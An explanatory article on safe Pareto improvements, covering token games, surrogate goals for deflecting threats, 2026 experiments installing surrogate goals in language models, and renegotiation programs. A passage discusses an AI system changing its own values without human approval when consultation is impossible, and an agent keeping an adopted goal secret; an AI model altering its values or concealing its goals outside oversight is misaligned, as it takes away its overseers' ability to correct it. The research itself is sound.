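Ordinary Chicken, without the option to concede, has no SPI of this kind. In the outcomes where one driver gets 5 and the other gets 1, the payoffs already add up to the largest available total, so neither driver can get more unless the other gets less. Any SPI must therefore leave payoffs of 5 and 1 unchanged for both drivers. A token game multiplies a player's payoffs by one number and adds another, and the only way to do this without changing 5 or 1 is to leave every payoff unchanged.

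Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove a general version of this result for two players who can't make payments. An SPI exists if every outcome that remains after eliminating dominated actions can be improved on by some lottery over the full game's outcomes. If two or more remaining outcomes with different payoffs can't be improved on this way, no SPI exists. If only one can't be, the answer depends on where its payoffs lie. For example, no SPI exists if they lie strictly between the best and the worst for both players, because stretching or shrinking a player's payoffs around a fixed point in the middle always lowers those on one side of it.

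Token games can thus work without payments if the players have good options that they would never use by default. In one example, two countries dispute a sea route, and a country that wins the disputed part gets 5 while the other gets 0. Claiming the whole route is a dominated action, but if both countries do it, one with its navy and the other by announcement, the country that uses its navy gets 8 and the other gets −1. If a lottery gives the default winner a two-thirds chance of being the one that uses its navy, the winner still gets 5 on average and the loser gets 2 instead of 0.

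Letting players destroy some of their own payoff can also help. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give an example in which an SPI must raise player 1's payoffs and leave player 2's unchanged. One default outcome gives them 4 and 0, and the SPI must turn this into 5 and 0. The players can reach 5 and 5, but player 2's extra 5 would change the incentives, so player 2 promises to destroy it. If a two-player game has no SPI without such promises, adding them can create an SPI that benefits one player, but never both.

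Payments between the players make an SPI possible more often. They do so whenever no default outcome has the largest possible total payoff. If some do, an SPI requires that one player get the same payoff in all of those outcomes, that this be the player's best or worst default payoff, and that the player have at least one other possible payoff.

Suppose we change ordinary Chicken so that driver A gets 6 instead of 5 for daring while B swerves. That is now the only outcome in which the two drivers' payoffs total 7. An SPI with payments can raise A's other payoffs from −9, 1 and 3 to −6, 2 and 3.6, while A's 6 and all of B's payoffs stay the same. B loses nothing by agreeing but has no positive reason to do so.

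Sauerberg and Oesterheld also propose selling a bet to an outsider. In ordinary Chicken, the drivers could promise always to swerve and use the papers only to decide who pays whom. If both write "dare", each pays 12 to whoever holds the bet, leaving each driver with minus 9, as in a crash. Otherwise the holder gets nothing. A buyer who thinks each driver will write "dare" with probability 1/6 would pay up to two thirds of a point (24/36), which the drivers split.

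This works in almost every game in which the players' total payoff can vary, but it needs strong assumptions. The buyer profits from conflict, so it must have no way to influence the players. The drivers must make no other commitments before the sale, and must not learn the price until they have played, because knowing it could affect their expectations. They must also be able to pay amounts as large as the harm from a crash, which is hard to imagine when the conflict is a major war.

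If players could prove what they would have done by default, they would not need any of these devices. The drivers could agree to swerve whenever both would have dared, which would give each 3 instead of minus 9. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* shows that an SPI of this type exists whenever some outcome that survives elimination can be Pareto-improved, so one exists even in ordinary Chicken. But a driver who knows about the agreement has an incentive to claim that it would have dared, so the proof has to be convincing.

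### How often the methods work

Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested most of these methods on 350,000 two-player games with random payoffs between 0 and 1, using 50,000 games for each size from three to nine actions per player. The table shows how often each method allowed an SPI, and how often it allowed one that could benefit both players.

| Method | An SPI exists | Both players can gain |
|---|---|---|
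| Agreeing on a single outcome or lottery | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| The same, with payments | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| New instructions to delegates | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| The same, with payments | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 8.0% |
| Token game, with destruction of payoffs | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| Token game, with payments | 46.3% | 13.3% |

Token games with payments allow an SPI far more often than the other methods, but in 71% of the games where they do, only one player can gain. If both players have to gain, token games with payments succeed only slightly more often than delegates with payments. The results also depend on which actions the players can rule out. Plain token games succeeded 13.5% of the time, rather than 9.0%, when the players also ruled out any action that was always worse than some random mixture of others.

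These percentages help compare methods but don't predict how often an SPI would be available in a real dispute. Random payoffs have no pattern, while a dispute that could end in war has one outcome that is terrible for everyone. The parties may also have substitutes for war, such as a simulation, that a randomly generated game would contain only by chance.

### The justification gap

Oesterheld sees a gap in the justification for SPIs, which is that an option can beat the default without beating every alternative. The token game illustrates this. Suppose that in Chicken with the option to concede, both drivers would by default swerve and get 3 each. The token game gives them 4 each. But if A could visibly throw away the steering wheel before B chose, B would swerve and A would get 5. A may therefore turn down the token game, even though it is certain to beat the default. If B reasons the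 same way and both throw away their wheels at once, each gets minus 9.

The desert example has the same gap. DiGiovanni explains that the SPI does at least as well as telling the commissions to play the real game, but may do worse than telling them to play some third game. For example, a parliament could promise its commission a bonus for winning the desert, which might frighten the other commission into backing down.

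The gap matters less when the default is the only realistic alternative. A company that always hires the same lawyer, and can't tell which other lawyers would be tougher, may only have to decide whether its usual lawyer should negotiate with or without the SPI. An AI developer is less likely to be in this position, because it could train many negotiators and test how tough each one is.

A more ambitious reply is to find a transformation that gives every strategy the parties might consider an improved version that is at least as good, so that no default has a special status. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé aim to do this with strategies in the form of computer programs. In the driving example, the transformation would also apply to the strategy of throwing away the wheel. A driver who did so would still get 5 if the other swerved, but if both did, the outcome would be less harmful than a full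 crash. A party might still not want to join, since a counterpart might bargain harder against parties that do.

Oesterheld has also suggested splitting the decision in two, which he calls decision factorization. The parties first decide whether to adopt the SPI, and then decide what other commitments to make. If A would make the same decision about the steering wheel either way, A can only gain by first making crashes less harmful. The argument fails if adopting the SPI changes that later decision, or if A has already thrown away the wheel. DiGiovanni concludes that some SPIs may work only if the agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments, especially SPIs in which the agent adopts a new goal to draw threats away from its real goals.

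## Surrogate goals as a way to deflect threats

A surrogate goal is a safe Pareto improvement that a party can set up alone. The party adds a goal that gives a threatener something harmless to threaten in place of what the party really cares about. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a business whose AI agent deals with a rival. The rival threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements unless the business leaves the local market. If the agent refuses and the rival follows through, the rival wastes $100 and the business loses customers.

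To prepare for such a threat, the owner makes the agent care as much about the rival burning $100 as about the rival spending $100 on negative ads. The rival can now threaten to burn its own money instead. Carrying out that threat costs the rival the same amount, and the threat is as likely to succeed, but if the agent refuses and the rival burns the money, the business is unharmed.

The method works only for acts that the rival would not otherwise want to carry out. If the rival expects negative ads to win it customers, it will run them anyway. A surrogate goal removes the damage from threats that fail, but it doesn't prevent extortion, because the agent gives in as often as before.

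According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work at the Center in 2016. Tobias Baumann coined the term a year later in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. In Baumann's example, Alice fears death threats, so she comes to care intensely about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. An extortionist can then threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her. Baumann suggests that people's strong reactions to burning flags or holy books might be a human parallel, though a debatable one. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea, and Oesterheld and Conitzer later generalized it into safe Pareto improvements.

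### Concession equivalence

DiGiovanni gives a precise version of "caring as much". A target's policy is α-concession-equivalent if, for any demand, the target is equally likely to concede to

- a surrogate threat, and
- an equally credible threat against its original goal that would cost the threatener α times as much to carry out.

If α is 1, burning $100 is as effective a threat as spending $100 on ads, so the rival has no reason to prefer either. If α is 10/9, burning $90 is as effective as spending $100 on ads, so the rival saves $10 by switching. The usual proposal sets α barely above 1, which is enough to make the rival prefer burning money. DiGiovanni adds that a higher α can compensate threateners who aren't sure the surrogate threat will work.

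A rule for responding to threats is enough to deflect them, as long as the rival can rely on the agent to follow it. The agent doesn't need new desires.

One could also keep the ratio at 1 and make the agent less willing to give in to threats against the original goal. The drawback, as Oesterheld and colleagues point out, is that a rival may overlook the surrogate goal, perhaps out of incompetence, and threaten to run ads as before. The agent would then be less willing to give in than it would have been without the surrogate goal.

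### Three counterparts

Suppose the rival demands a concession that would cost the business $300 and bring the rival $300. The ads would cost the rival $100 and the business $1,000. The agent can't tell real threats from bluffs and gives in 70% of the time. This rival isn't bluffing, so it runs the ads whenever the agent refuses. On average, the business loses 0.7 × 300 + 0.3 × 1,000 = $510, and the rival gains 0.7 × 300 − 0.3 × 100 = $180.

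The owner now makes the agent respond to a threat to burn $90 as it would to a threat to spend $100 on ads. The table shows the effect with three counterparts.

| Counterpart | Business's average loss, before | After | Counterpart's average gain, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches to threatening to burn money | $510 | $210 | $180 | $183 |
| Ignores the surrogate goal | $510 | $510 | $180 | $180 |
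| Would not have made a threat before | $0 | $210 | $0 | $183 |

A counterpart that switches its threat to the surrogate goal is slightly better off, and the business saves $300. One that ignores the surrogate goal gets the same response as before, because the agent still cares about the ads.

The last counterpart would face $700 in legal costs if it ran the ads, on top of the $100 for the ads. It would lose $30 on average by threatening to run them, so it used to leave the business alone. Burning money carries no legal costs, so this counterpart can now profit by threatening to do that instead. The surrogate goal therefore does not robustly improve the business's payoff across all counterparts. It helps on average only if there are fewer than ten counterparts like this one for every seven that switch from one threat to the other.

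The agent let the newcomer in because it measured the newcomer's costs wrongly. Running the ads would cost the newcomer $800, so a concession-equivalent agent would treat only a threat to burn $720 as being as serious as the threat to run the ads. The newcomer would lose $6 on average by making that threat, so it would stay away.

Even an agent that measures costs perfectly would attract a few new threateners, because the surrogate threat has to be slightly cheaper than the original. With a 10% discount, the new threateners are those for whom the ads would cost between $700 and about $778. With a 1% discount, the upper limit falls to about $707. DiGiovanni calls the arrangement an approximate safe Pareto improvement and accepts that a small discount may also raise the threatener's demands very slightly.

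Baumann calls a surrogate goal threatener-neutral if it leaves threats exactly as attractive as they were, and recommends getting as close to this as possible. Making threats more attractive helps extortionists gain resources. Making them less attractive, for example by vowing never to give in, may lead threateners to punish the agent to discourage such vows. They would target the original goal, since that is what the agent cares about when deciding whether to make the vow. Baumann doesn't consider this objection decisive, and thinks such vows may still be useful once a surrogate goal is in place to absorb the punishment.

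Neutrality is hard to maintain because costs change. Better mining could make platinum spheres cheaper, or industrial demand could make them more expensive. Baumann therefore suggests choosing a surrogate whose cost to the threatener rises and falls with the cost of the original threat, or even a rule that picks a different surrogate for each situation.

### The price of a cheaper threat

A surrogate threat that is easier to carry out also strengthens counterparts that would have made a threat anyway. Baumann (2019) calculates by how much in *Surrogate goals and private information*. If the threatener carries out its threat, the target loses *T* and the threatener loses *C*. If the target gives in instead, it pays the threatener *R*. Let *k*, from 0 to 1, measure how credible the threat is, so that failing to agree is worth −*kT* to the target and −*kC* to the threatener.

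Compared with failing to agree, a payment of *R* leaves the target better off by *kT* − *R* and the threatener better off by *kC* + *R*. Nash's bargaining solution is the payment that maximizes the product of these two gains,

(*kT* − *R*)(*kC* + *R*).

The derivative with respect to *R* is *kT* − *kC* − 2*R*, which is zero when

*R* = *k*(*T* − *C*)/2.

Suppose the threat is fully credible, so *k* is 1, and the target stands to lose 100. If the threatener would lose 40 by carrying out the threat, the target pays 30. If the threatener would lose only 20 by carrying out a surrogate threat, the target pays 40. The payment rises by half of the reduction in the threatener's loss, because a threatener with less to lose if bargaining fails can hold out for more. Baumann treats the formula as a guide to the direction of the effect, since what a failure to agree is worth to each side is debatable.

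Whether the extra 10 is worth paying depends on how often negotiations fail. Let *q* be the chance that they fail and the threatener carries out its threat. Without the surrogate goal, the target loses 30(1 − *q*) + 100*q* on average. With it, the target loses 40(1 − *q*), because the surrogate threat does no real harm. The surrogate goal is better if *q* is above 1/11, or about 9%. If carrying out the surrogate threat costs the threatener 39 instead of 20, the payment is only 30.5, and the surrogate goal is better if *q* is above about 0.5%. A small discount therefore makes the surrogate goal worthwhile even when threats are rarely carried out, provided the discount is enough to make the threatener switch.

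### Private information about costs

The necessary discount depends on the threatener's costs, which the target may not know. Private information also helps explain why anyone carries out threats. Once a target has refused, a threatener that would only lose by following through has no reason to do so, and a target that knows this will always refuse. But some threateners gain more in reputation than they spend by following through, and only they know it. A target that stands to lose 100 should pay 30 if it thinks the chance of facing such a threatener is above 30%. If it thinks the chance is lower, it refuses, and the threatener sometimes follows through.

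A threatener that knows its payoffs from carrying out each of two threats chooses the threat with the higher payoff. In an example from Baumann, these payoffs are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The target can set only how much better the surrogate threat is for the threatener on average. The table applies Baumann's formulas to fully credible threats.

| Average advantage of the surrogate threat | Chance that the threatener chooses it | Average increase in the payment |
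|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.28 |
| 1 | 76% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 92% | 1.03 |
| 3 | 98% | 1.50 |

A target can't have both a high chance of deflecting the threat and a negligible increase in the payment. The right compromise depends on how much harm the target expects from threats against its original goal. If that harm averages 10, raising the advantage from 1 to 2 prevents about 1.6 of harm for an extra payment of 0.4. Raising it from 3 to 4 prevents only 0.15 for an extra payment of 0.5. Baumann argues that when the possible harm is very large, avoiding it can still justify a substantial loss of bargaining power.

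The compromise is much less severe if the two payoffs move together. With a correlation of 0.9, an average advantage of 1 deflects about 99% of threats instead of 76%, and the payment rises by 0.50 instead of 0.60. This is a strong reason to choose a surrogate that resembles the original threat in everything except the harm it does.

The threatener may also be unsure how much the target cares about the surrogate. *Surrogate goals under uncertainty* (Baumann, 2019) models this by giving each goal a level of vulnerability, *x*, which the threatener can only estimate. If a threat's value to the threatener is proportional to *x*, only the average estimate matters, and the surrogate needs to look only slightly more vulnerable than the original goal. But a threatener might dislike the risk of choosing a threat that the target doesn't care about.

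Baumann represents such a threatener by the value function 1 − 1/*x*, which falls steeply as *x* approaches zero. Suppose the threatener knows exactly how vulnerable the original goal is, but its estimate of the surrogate's vulnerability follows a lognormal distribution, a common model for the product of many independent factors. If the estimate is typically off by a factor of about 2.7, the median estimate must be at least 1.65 times the vulnerability of the original goal to deflect the threat. If it is typically off by a factor of 7.4, the median must be at least 7.4 times as high. Baumann adds that real threateners' preferences may not create such a severe trade-off.

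### Making the goal believable

A surrogate goal can deflect a threat only if the threatener believes the goal is real. If Alice adopts her surrogate goal but the extortionist thinks it is a trick, he will threaten her life as before. She still cares about her life, so she responds as she would have without the surrogate goal, and Baumann concludes that she is at least no worse off.

People usually infer what others want from what they do. Alice looks both ways before crossing the road and sees a doctor when she is ill, so an extortionist can tell that she wants to live. *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (Baumann, 2018) explains why her surrogate goal of preventing platinum spheres is harder to demonstrate. She doesn't want to waste resources on it, but if she never acts on it, nobody has reason to believe that she cares about it. She could use some resources to prevent spheres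 and convince others, but that is a further drawback of the surrogate goal.

AI systems might avoid this problem if others could inspect their goals directly or run faithful simulations of them. Developers could also build in the surrogate goal from the start. According to Baumann, an agent that adopts one later should announce the change before making it, because afterwards it will want to keep the new goal secret to avoid attracting threats.

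Inspection helps only if threateners judge each target individually. In a fight, people punch each other in the face because they know that people in general dislike it. Someone who claimed to mind a light tap on the chest even more would persuade no one. Baumann argues that when threateners judge by the group, a large part of the group has to adopt the surrogate goal together, and that this may partly explain why surrogate goals are rare among people. A punch can also end the fight by knocking out the opponent, which a tap can't credibly do.

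An extortionist may prefer to threaten the original goal if other people share it. If Alice's relatives also want her to live, a death threat puts pressure on the whole family, while a threat to make a platinum sphere puts pressure only on her. Baumann suggests matching each original goal to a surrogate so that people with similar goals get similar surrogates. That would take coordination, and someone might gain by choosing a different surrogate from the one assigned.

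### Choosing and keeping a surrogate goal

An agent can limit wasted effort by choosing a surrogate goal about something that almost never happens except as a threat, such as the platinum sphere. It could also adopt a dormant goal, which takes effect only when someone makes a threat. With such a goal, Alice would object to a sphere made to extort her but not to one made for a museum. The agent must then recognize threats, which can be hard to distinguish from ordinary trade. For example, a supplier who will stop deliveries unless the price goes up might be making a threat or just an offer.

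The threatener should also be unable to attack both the surrogate goal and the original goal with one act. If Alice's surrogate goal were to prevent murder, a death threat would target both that goal and her life. Even if the goals are unrelated, an extortionist seeking maximum pressure might threaten both. Baumann recommends a surrogate goal with no upper limit, such as one that counts larger spheres as worse than smaller ones, so that the extortionist can raise the stakes without adding a death threat.

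Yudkowsky objects that the new goal may not be stable. Once Alice truly hates platinum spheres, she has the same reason to protect herself from sphere threats that she once had for death threats. She might adopt a second surrogate goal to protect the first, or delete the first so that nobody can use it against her. Baumann replies that she could commit to keeping her modified goals. But a ban on all further changes could also prevent useful ones. A commenter on the post suggests choosing an event that sometimes happens naturally and is easy to prevent, because if Alice deleted the goal, she would stop preventing events that happen even without threats.

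An agent that follows updateless decision theory may not have this problem, because it chooses the best overall policy instead of the best action at each moment. If the best policy for protecting Alice's life includes taking sphere threats seriously, the agent will take them seriously without changing its goals.

Rules meant to keep AI systems safe could also prevent them from adopting surrogate goals. DiGiovanni imagines developers who forbid their system to change its values without human approval. If the system could no longer reach any humans, it could not adopt a surrogate goal, even to avoid a disastrous conflict. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when consultation is impossible. The system would have to recognize a genuine surrogate goal without human help, so developers would need to define the exception narrowly.

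### Installing the behaviour in language models

Work on surrogate goals was theoretical until April 2026, when Oesterheld and colleagues published the first experiments. They tested whether language models can respond to threats of burning money as they do to ordinary threats. They used GPT-4 to draft 101 threat scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its business directory. It threatens either to spread damaging rumours, at a stated cost to itself, or to burn the same amount of money.

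Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as a threat to spend $100 baking pineapple pizzas. In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made the test trivial. Others gave in to pointless threats as often as to serious ones. The researchers therefore instructed the models to give in to highly effective threats and ignore pointless ones, so the results don't show how the models would behave without those instructions.

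They compared four methods:

- A simple prompt that explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one.
- A three-step procedure that calls the model separately for each step. The model first decides whether the text contains a threat to burn money, then rewrites any such threat as the corresponding ordinary threat, and finally responds to the rewritten version.
- The same procedure, with a model that has had extra training in the rewriting step.
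- Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples. The model learns to answer a threat to burn money with the response it would give to the ordinary threat.

The three steps are separate because a model that knows it faces a surrogate threat may be less inclined to give in, knowing that the threat can't hurt the user. In the last step, the model sees only an ordinary threat, so if the first two steps work perfectly, it must respond as it would by default.

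Oesterheld and colleagues measured the error as the squared difference between the chance that the modified model gives in to the surrogate threat and the chance that the original model gives in to the ordinary threat, averaged over the scenarios. They estimated each chance from 20 responses and corrected for the resulting noise. An error of 0.001 corresponds to a typical difference of about 3 percentage points.

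Fine-tuning matched the default responses most closely, the three-step procedure was a close second, and the simple prompt was far behind. The order was the same for every model, but the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. That model also refused so many rewriting tasks that the three-step procedure produced results for only 55 of its 101 scenarios. Fine-tuning worked better with the model's own earlier responses than with responses from the more capable GPT-4.

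A surrogate goal shouldn't affect anything else the model does. To check this, the researchers wrote 1,216 scenarios in which the model could prevent money from burning but nobody was making a threat. Some were deliberately tricky, such as one in which a bush fire was "threatening" a house full of cash. The table shows roughly how much each method changed the chance that the model would act to save the money.

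| Method | Match with default responses to threats | Change when there was no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, answering at once | Poor | More than 10 percentage points |
| Simple prompt, reasoning first | Poor | Slightly over 5 points |
| Three-step procedure | Close | At most 1–5 points, depending on the model |
| Fine-tuning | Closest | About 9 points |

Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged, and neither made the models generally more likely to give in to pointless threats. Both had little or no effect on scores in standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The simple prompt did much worse, lowering Claude 3 Opus's scores considerably, apparently because the model refused more questions, though it did not lower GPT-4's. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step procedure overall, because it changes the model's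 response only when it detects a surrogate threat.

A low average error doesn't rule out exploitation. An error of 0.001 could mean a difference of 3 percentage points in every scenario, or a difference of 32 points in one scenario and none in the other hundred. If the agent were 32 points more likely to give in to a threat to burn money in that scenario, a threatener who discovered this could exploit it repeatedly.

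The models were also old: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus all date from 2024 or earlier, and the fine-tuning took place in April 2024. Newer models may follow a simple prompt more accurately, but they may also notice more often that a surrogate threat is harmless.

The models could only give in or refuse. A real business could also respond to negative ads with its own campaign, but it is unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. A real threat might also involve a third party that burning money would not affect. Above all, the study tested whether developers can install the behaviour, not whether threateners respond to it. No threatener in the experiment chose between running ads and burning money, or decided whether to believe in the surrogate goal. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that future studies could measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat.

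## Whether each party would agree to a safe Pareto improvement

A safe Pareto improvement leaves no party worse off if all of them adopt it. A party might still decline, because it has to choose before it knows what the others will do, and they may treat it differently once they see that it is willing to take part.

The problem is smaller if the parties can sign a joint agreement, as the drivers do in Sauerberg and Oesterheld's token games. But rival governments or AI systems may each have to write their own strategy without one.

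DiGiovanni identifies three risks for a party in this position. To illustrate them, suppose A demands 60 of the 100 in the demand game, and real conflict leaves each party with minus 40. A is considering an offer to settle any conflict by a simulated war, which would leave each with minus 10.

- B takes part and bargains harder. B would have demanded 40, but demands 60 now that failure costs less. A gets minus 10 instead of 60.
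- B stays out and bargains harder. B sees the offer as a sign that A fears a real war, so it refuses the simulation and demands 60 instead of 40. A gets minus 40 instead of 60.
- The parties insist on different SPIs. Both would have demanded 60 anyway. A will accept only a simulated war, which it expects to win, and B will accept only a coin toss. Each gets minus 40, as if nobody had offered anything.

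These risks differ from Oesterheld's justification gap because they could make a party prefer its original strategy to the SPI, whereas the gap concerns whether a party would prefer some third option.

### The Scheduling Game

DiGiovanni and colleagues study these risks in a game where two people, A and B, have AI assistants arrange a meeting. Each assistant names one of three time slots, and the meeting happens only if they name the same one. A likes slot 1 best and B likes slot 2 best, but both would rather meet in slot 3 than not at all.

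| | B names slot 1 | B names slot 2 | B names slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A names slot 1 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A names slot 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| A names slot 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each party submits a program that can read the other's program before naming a slot. The parties submit at the same time, so each has to guess what the other will submit and picks the program that does best on average given that guess. DiGiovanni and colleagues call the result a subjective equilibrium. Unlike in a Nash equilibrium, the guesses can be wrong.

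Being able to read each other's programs doesn't ensure that A and B will meet. B might submit "always slot 2", or a flexible program that names slot 1 if A's program is "always slot 1" and otherwise names slot 2. Let *q* be the chance that B's program is the flexible one. A gets 3*q* on average if it submits "always slot 1" and 1 for certain if it submits "always slot 2", so it does better by insisting on slot 1 if *q* is above one third. If B reasons in the same way about A, then A submits "always slot 1", B submits "always slot 2", and they don't meet.

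### Renegotiation programs

A renegotiation program adds a second stage to whatever program the party would otherwise have submitted, which is its default program. It works in four steps:

1. Read the counterpart's program. If that is not a renegotiation program, follow the default program and stop.
2. Otherwise, work out which slots the two default programs would name against each other.
3. Apply a renegotiation rule, which replaces some outcomes with others and never leaves either party worse off. Check whether the counterpart's rule produces the same replacement.
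4. If it does, play one's part in the replacement. If not, play one's part in the original outcome.

Suppose both parties use a rule that replaces every mismatch with slot 3. If both default programs are stubborn, the parties then meet in slot 3 and each gets 1 instead of 0. If the default programs agree on slot 1, the parties still meet there. The rule can't lower anyone's payoff, so adding it to both parties' programs is a safe Pareto improvement, whatever the default programs are.

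A still has to decide whether to add the second stage without knowing whether B will do so. DiGiovanni and colleagues compare A's payoff with and without it in every case that could arise:

- B's program does not renegotiate. A's program then follows its default, so A gets the same as before, as long as B's program responds to A's as it would have responded to the default alone.
- B's program renegotiates, but its rule produces a different replacement. Both parties then play the original outcome, and again A gets the same as before.
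- Both rules produce the same replacement. A gets at least as much as before, and possibly more.

A therefore never loses by adding the second stage, and doesn't need to know how likely each case is. The argument requires A to be certain that nobody will punish renegotiation, meaning that if no renegotiation takes place, each party's program treats a renegotiation program exactly as it would treat that program's default. The argument also needs a tie-breaking rule, because A gains nothing from the second stage if A is sure that B won't renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that a party in this position adds it anyway.

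### Choosing among improvements

The result shows that each party prefers some renegotiation program, but not which one. A would like a rule that replaces every mismatch with slot 1, while B would like the replacement to be slot 2. If they each use their favourite rule, the replacements differ and the meeting still doesn't happen. The original dispute then recurs as a dispute over which improvement to adopt, which Oesterheld and Conitzer call the SPI selection problem.

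Similar disputes arise whenever players can choose among several improvements. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025) studies players who can promise each other payments before a game, and acknowledges that each would favour the arrangement that gives it the larger share. The paper argues that this problem is limited in practice, partly because any player can end the promise stage right after the first promises. Those promises are capped, so a bad result can't be far from the results of the original game. This limits the damage from a disagreement, but the players still need a way to settle it.

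Sauerberg and Oesterheld show how to compute the best token game for many objectives, such as the highest total payoff. This helps parties who share an objective, but parties who disagree about what is fair would first have to agree on an objective.

### Accepting a set of outcomes

DiGiovanni and colleagues have each party accept a set of outcomes instead of naming a single replacement. If the default programs fail to agree, the renegotiation programs compare these sets. If the sets overlap, a selection rule picks an outcome from the overlap that no other outcome there would improve on for both parties. If they don't, the original outcome stands. The parties can also accept lotteries, such as meeting in slot 1 with 80% probability and otherwise not meeting, which is worth 2.4 to A and 0.8 to B.

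Suppose A accepts slot 1, which gives A 3 and B 1, and any outcome that is no better than slot 1 for either party. B does the same with slot 2, which gives A 1 and B 3. The best outcome that both accept is slot 3, which gives each party 1. A can still get 3 if B turns out to accept slot 1, because A still accepts it too.

The parties have to use the same selection rule, but DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that this doesn't reopen the dispute, because a party that dislikes a rule can make up for it by changing its set. For example, if both sets contain only the coin toss between slots 1 and 2, every selection rule picks the coin toss. The parties still have to agree on a rule, but neither has a reason to prefer a particular one.

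### When a fallback costs a better deal

A party that wants to avoid the worst outcomes might simply add slot 3 to its set in all cases. This can cost it a better deal. Suppose A bargains very hard and accepts only outcomes that give B at most 0.8. Consider two possible counterparts:

- A tough B accepts only outcomes that give A at most 1 and itself at least 1. The two sets don't overlap, so the meeting never happens. Adding slot 3 to A's set creates an overlap and gives A 1 instead of 0.
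- A lenient B accepts anything that gives A at most 2.4. The best outcome in both sets gives A 2.4 and B 0.8. If A adds slot 3, the overlap also contains an outcome that is better for B, and the selection rule might pick it. A would then get 1 instead of 2.4.

The solution is to let each party's set depend on how the other party chooses its set. A's program first computes the outcome it would reach with this particular B. It then adds to A's set only outcomes that leave A at least as well off and raise B's payoff to 1 if it would have been lower, but no further. The added outcomes include slot 3 if B is the tough version. If B is the lenient version, they include an outcome worth 2.4 to A and 1 to B, but not slot 3.

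| A's set | A's payoff with the tough B | A's payoff with the lenient B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 2.4 |
| Slot 3 always added | 1 | 2.4 or 1, depending on the selection rule |
| Additions depend on B | 1 | 2.4 |

A stops at 1 because B gets at least 1 in every efficient outcome, meaning an outcome that no other outcome improves on for both parties. The efficient outcomes here are slot 1, slot 2 and the lotteries between them, which give each party between 1 and 3. DiGiovanni and colleagues call the pair of lowest efficient payoffs, here 1 and 1, the Pareto meet minimum.

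If A's additions never make A worse off, A has no reason to leave them out, and the same is true of B. Suppose both make their additions after a mismatch. A's additions give B exactly 1 and A from 1 to 3, while B's give A exactly 1 and B from 1 to 3. Both lists include slot 3, so each party is guaranteed at least 1, even if they never agree on anything better.

The coin toss between slots 1 and 2 is worth 2 to each party. If A also accepted it, a B that was prepared to accept slot 1, for a payoff of 1, could get 2 by removing slot 1 from its set. A would then get 2 instead of 3. By never offering B more than B's lowest efficient payoff, A gives B no such reason to remove slot 1.

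The proof also requires that adding outcomes at least as good for both parties as the one already selected never makes the selection rule produce a worse outcome for either party. Each party must also be certain that its counterpart won't respond to the additions by accepting less.

### How much the guarantee is worth

The value of the guarantee depends on how bad conflict is compared with giving in. In the game of Chicken described earlier, a driver who swerves while the other dares gets 1, which is the lowest payoff a driver can get in an efficient outcome. The guarantee therefore replaces a crash worth minus 9 to each driver with an outcome worth at least 1 to each. In the demand game, an efficient split can leave a party with nothing, so the guarantee raises each party's payoff from minus 40 to zero.

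In general, each party is guaranteed to do no worse than if it had given in completely to the other's demands. This guarantee is weak in an ordinary negotiation but much stronger in a nuclear crisis. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that it rules out annihilation if two nuclear powers would both rather yield to any demand than be annihilated.

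Agreeing to a safe Pareto improvement does not ensure that the parties reach an efficient deal. Suppose they renegotiate for ten rounds, and each round must improve on the previous outcome. A expects B to keep conceding until A has a payoff of nearly 3, so A makes only tiny concessions. If B expects the same of A, both finish with barely more than 1, although a coin toss would have given each of them 2 on average. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that this can happen however many rounds there are.

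Earlier results gave the same guarantee under different conditions. Matthew Rabin showed in the 1990s that players who talk before a game are guaranteed their lowest efficient payoffs if they know each other's strategies, but not if they might be wrong about those strategies. Yudkowsky later described a procedure for parties with different ideas of fairness that secures these payoffs if everyone uses it, but the Center on Long-Term Risk notes that he did not prove each party would prefer to use it. The newer theorem covers parties with mistaken beliefs and gives each of them a reason to take part, but only if its assumptions hold.

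### Would anyone punish renegotiation?

Punishing renegotiation seems pointless, so one might assume that nobody will do it. If B doesn't renegotiate, A's renegotiation program behaves exactly like its default, so B gains nothing by treating the two differently. DiGiovanni raises two objections to this argument.

B might base its demands on coarse facts about A, such as whether A uses SPIs at all. Responding to every detail of A's program can be dangerous for B, because A could write those details to get the response it wants. For example, if B gives in to stubborn programs, A has a reason to submit one. B might instead have a fixed policy of demanding more from anyone who uses SPIs, because it believes such parties are generally keen to avoid conflict.

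In the Scheduling Game, such a B might give in to a plain "always slot 1" program but insist on slot 2 against any renegotiation program. A would then get 3 with the plain program and 0 with the renegotiation program. If A instead meets a stubborn B that is willing to renegotiate to slot 3, A gets 1 by renegotiating and 0 otherwise. If renegotiating changes A's payoff only against these two kinds of B, it raises A's average payoff only if the second kind is more than three times as common as the first.

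The other objection is to the published algorithm for comparing sets. A's additions depend on the outcome that A would otherwise have reached with B, but A makes them for any B that uses the same kind of program, including one that has just become more demanding. Suppose A accepts only slot 1, and B would have accepted it too, for a payoff of 1. B now decides to accept only slots 2 and 3. Without A's additions, B would risk having no meeting. With them, B still gets 1 from slot 3, and it gets 3 if A turns out to accept slot 2. B therefore loses nothing by bargaining harder, while A gets 1 instead of 3.

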